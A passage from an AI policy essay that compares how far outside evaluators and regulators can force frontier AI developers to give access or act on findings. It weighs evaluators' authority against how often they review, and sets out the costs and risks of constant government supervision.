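| Arrangement | The developer refuses access | The developer ignores a finding |
|---|---|---|
| EU code and AI Act | The Commission can demand access and fine a refusal | The Commission can fine the developer or restrict the model if it has broken the Act |
| California SB 53 | Outsiders have no right of access | No penalty unless the company broke the law or its own framework |
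| Illinois SB 315 | The attorney general can probably seek a fine | The finding can appear in the redacted report; a fine is possible if the company broke the law or its own framework |
| METR's voluntary access at Anthropic | METR can protest or leave | METR can publish, subject to redactions |
| Anthropic's June framework | The agency can seek a ban on new releases until the company provides access | The same, if the finding is a significant risk of catastrophe |
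| Wills's supervisors | They can use legal powers to get the information | They can delay, change or block a release |

Frequency barely matters in the left-hand column, because an evaluator who gets no answers learns no more by coming every day than by coming once a year. The size of the penalty also matters. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that SB 315 covers, and a much smaller share for the leading companies. A company with something serious to hide might prefer to pay the fine, whereas stopping its next release would cost it far more.

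Outside evaluators don't always need legal authority to get changes made, though. METR got Anthropic to fix a weakness in its monitoring and revise a risk report without being able to order either change. Publicity and goodwill seem to work when a fix is easy. There is no example of a developer giving up a release solely because an outsider without legal powers advised it to.

Even a regulator with enough authority may not act in time. The Federal Reserve had ample power over Silicon Valley Bank but was still preparing its enforcement action when the bank failed. An AI agency that had to sue before it could act might be even slower, although Anthropic's framework allows for emergency measures.

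The claim that authority matters more than frequency therefore holds best at the start. Evaluators first need access that developers would face serious consequences for refusing, and someone with power over the developer must be required to respond to their findings by a deadline. Once both conditions are met, more frequent review becomes valuable because evaluators can act on the changes they find. Neither condition requires the unlimited discretion of Wills's supervisors.

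### The case against constant government supervision

Constant supervision requires many experts. In 2014 the New York Fed had the equivalent of about 21 full-time staff, including visiting specialists, for each of the largest companies it supervised. Staffing five AI developers at that level would take about 105 people, many of whom could earn far more at those developers. The government could recover the cost through fees, as Illinois plans to do for administering its law, but that wouldn't ease the shortage of qualified people.

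Officials can also use their discretion for political ends. A government could delay a company's model because its chief executive had criticised the president, or approve a favoured company's model too easily. ARI, an advocacy group, says the Trump administration regularly prevents frontier releases "based on unspecified criteria". Amodei wants a defined administrative process to avoid "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls", and Anthropic's framework would let companies challenge decisions in court. These protections take time and would make it harder for officials to act on dangers the law doesn't cover.

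Secrecy may make companies franker, but it also makes misuse harder to detect, and the public can't tell whether a supervisor that says little publicly is satisfied, captured by industry or overruled. Under the Illinois law, the state's first annual report on safety incidents isn't due until January 2029, and it will contain only anonymised, combined information. METR's reviews have been more informative than that, even with heavy redactions. A government supervisor could publish similar reports, but a law would probably have to require it.

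Assigning a team of supervisors to each company is practical only while there are few companies. Twenty developers would need 420 supervisors at the New York Fed's staffing level. Legislators could keep the number down by requiring supervision only for companies within a year of the best, which is how Brundage and colleagues define the frontier. But a company two years behind would then escape supervision, even though it may eventually build a model as dangerous as today's best. A fixed threshold, such as the 10^26 operations in California and Illinois, would keep covering such companies, but more companies would cross it each year as computing became cheaper.
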